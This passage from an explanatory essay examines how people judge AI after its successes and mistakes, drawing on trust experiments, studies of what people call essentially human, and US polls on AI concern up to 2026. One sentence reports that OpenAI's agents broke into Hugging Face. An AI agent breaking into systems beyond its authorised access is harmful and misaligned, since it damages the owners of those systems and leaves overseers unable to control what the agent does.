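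Dreyfuss and Raux then showed about 800 people one of ChatGPT's successes or failures and asked them to predict its answer to another problem. By their estimates, a success on one of the hardest problems raised people's confidence by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

Deep Blue could beat Kasparov, which people find extremely hard, but could not play checkers, which they find easy. If people judge champion machines as they judged these problems, news of the win would have made Deep Blue seem more capable than it was, and the experts' examples of what it could not do would then have lowered people's opinion of it again. The same habit could lead people to overestimate a machine in the week it wins and later dismiss its successors over a silly mistake. Nobody has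 tested this on a chess match, but it is a reasonable reading of the results.

Silly mistakes can put people off. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some missed the point in a way a person might, while others made no sense. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some articles, 49% of parents who had seen the more reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the nonsensical ones. Watson's Toronto answer was a nonsensical mistake, and it made Watson look worse than its overall record justified.

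*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same effect on use. In the study, 577 people saw an AI tool draw diagrams and make mistakes on either the simplest or the most complicated ones. They could then bid for the chance to use it and win 50 cents. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error in ten to 21 cents after five in ten. But mistakes on easy diagrams lowered it only about one cent more than mistakes on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pattern of errors was simple, so people may have learned when to trust the tool, which is much harder with a chatbot.

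The way a machine is described also affects how much people rely on it. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI was better than the human at problems humans found hard and worse at the others. When it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result gives some support to Darwiche's view that plainer descriptions of AI would stop people from reading too much into it.

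### What people call essentially human

People may also play down a machine's success because it threatens how they see themselves. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in this when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes Santoro as recalling that "the talk would gravitate to what the AI couldn't yet do."

Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with 5,111 people in total. They listed ten traits that people thought AI shared to some extent, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a personality and holding beliefs. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive traits higher ratings.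 In a later study, just mentioning that AI was advancing had the same effect.

Santoro and Monin named this the AI effect, but their result supports only part of the older idea of that name. They had expected readers to downgrade logic and the other shared traits, but readers did not. They seem only to have given more weight to the traits machines lacked. The participants were also judging what makes someone human, not whether AI is dangerous. A person could decide that love matters more than logic to being human and be just as worried about a machine that has only logic.

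### What people told pollsters

Lee's 1970 survey found that some Americans saw the computer as an autonomous thinking machine, but pollsters seldom repeated a question about AI in the following decades. Fast and Horvitz noted in 2017 that the polls they knew of were recent and did not track opinion over time.

The Monmouth University Poll is one of the few sources that allow a longer comparison. In January 2023, 9% of Americans polled said AI would do more good than harm to society, compared with 20% in a 1987 survey that Monmouth cited. In Monmouth's own polls, the share who were very or somewhat worried that machines with AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023.

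The Pew Research Center has the best record for the period around ChatGPT's release, because it repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew also asked in separate surveys whether people had ever used ChatGPT.

| When Pew asked | More concerned than excited | Had ever used ChatGPT |
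|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | not yet released |
| December 2022 | 38% | not asked |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| First half of 2025 | 50% | 34% |

Pew carried out the December 2022 survey about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, when most people had not tried it. Concern then rose by 14 percentage points in less than eight months and stayed near the new level for the next two years.

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This is higher than Monmouth's 55%, but the two polls worded their questions differently, which may explain some of the gap. The Quinnipiac poll also came soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in the same month that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

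AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, published another poll in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. It found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both main parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. People can hold the majority view because they worry about jobs, fraud or schoolwork, so the result doesn't show that they fear general AI.

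Since wording makes such a difference, it helps to look at several questions together. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

### Why concern rose

If reassurance from experts held concern back, people should have worried less while experts were dismissive. Newspaper coverage in the 1990s fits this, but AI's poor reputation explains that coverage just as well. Monmouth's 2015 poll and the British surveys from around the time of AlphaGo's match fit it badly. More than four in ten Americans were already worried about the survival of the human race before the White House council and Darwiche published their reassurances. Concern might have been even higher without the experts' reassurance, but a poll can't show what people would have thought if they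 had heard something else.

Experts had also become more divided by 2023. In May, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Public concern rose around the same time. Experts may therefore have had a good deal of influence on public opinion, but they may have used it to frighten people as well as to reassure them.

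Another possibility is that the public was worried all along and paid little attention to experts. The early polls partly support this, because they show that many people were already worried when most AI systems were plainly narrow. But a constant level of worry can't explain a 14-point jump in a few months, and Monmouth's figure had also risen since 2015.

Direct experience of chatbots probably does not explain the jump in concern by itself. ChatGPT let people see for themselves that a machine could do many different things, but only 18% of American adults had used it by the summer of 2023. For these users alone to account for the 14-point rise, more than three-quarters of them would have had to become more concerned than excited. The share of adults who had used it then almost doubled by 2025, while concern stayed about the same. Using a chatbot may still have changed many minds, if it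 reassured some people and alarmed others.

News coverage reached far more people than ChatGPT did, and articles that touched on danger became about seven times as common in the months when concern jumped. News coverage is therefore a more likely cause of the 2023 rise in concern than direct use of ChatGPT. But journalists and the public may both have been reacting to the same events, such as new models and experts' warnings, and Ryazanov and colleagues did not study what readers believed.

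None of these studies measured the effect of expert dismissal. Dreyfuss and Raux came closest with an experiment that presented an AI as a black box, but they measured how people used it, not how much they feared it. In a direct test, researchers would give all participants the same report of a machine's victory and add, for half of them, an expert's statement that the machine can do nothing else. They would then need to ask separately about that machine, about how close general AI is, and about AI as a whole. Most pollsters ask only about AI as a whole, and a person who fully accepted that Deep Blue was harmless could still have told them that AI was frightening.
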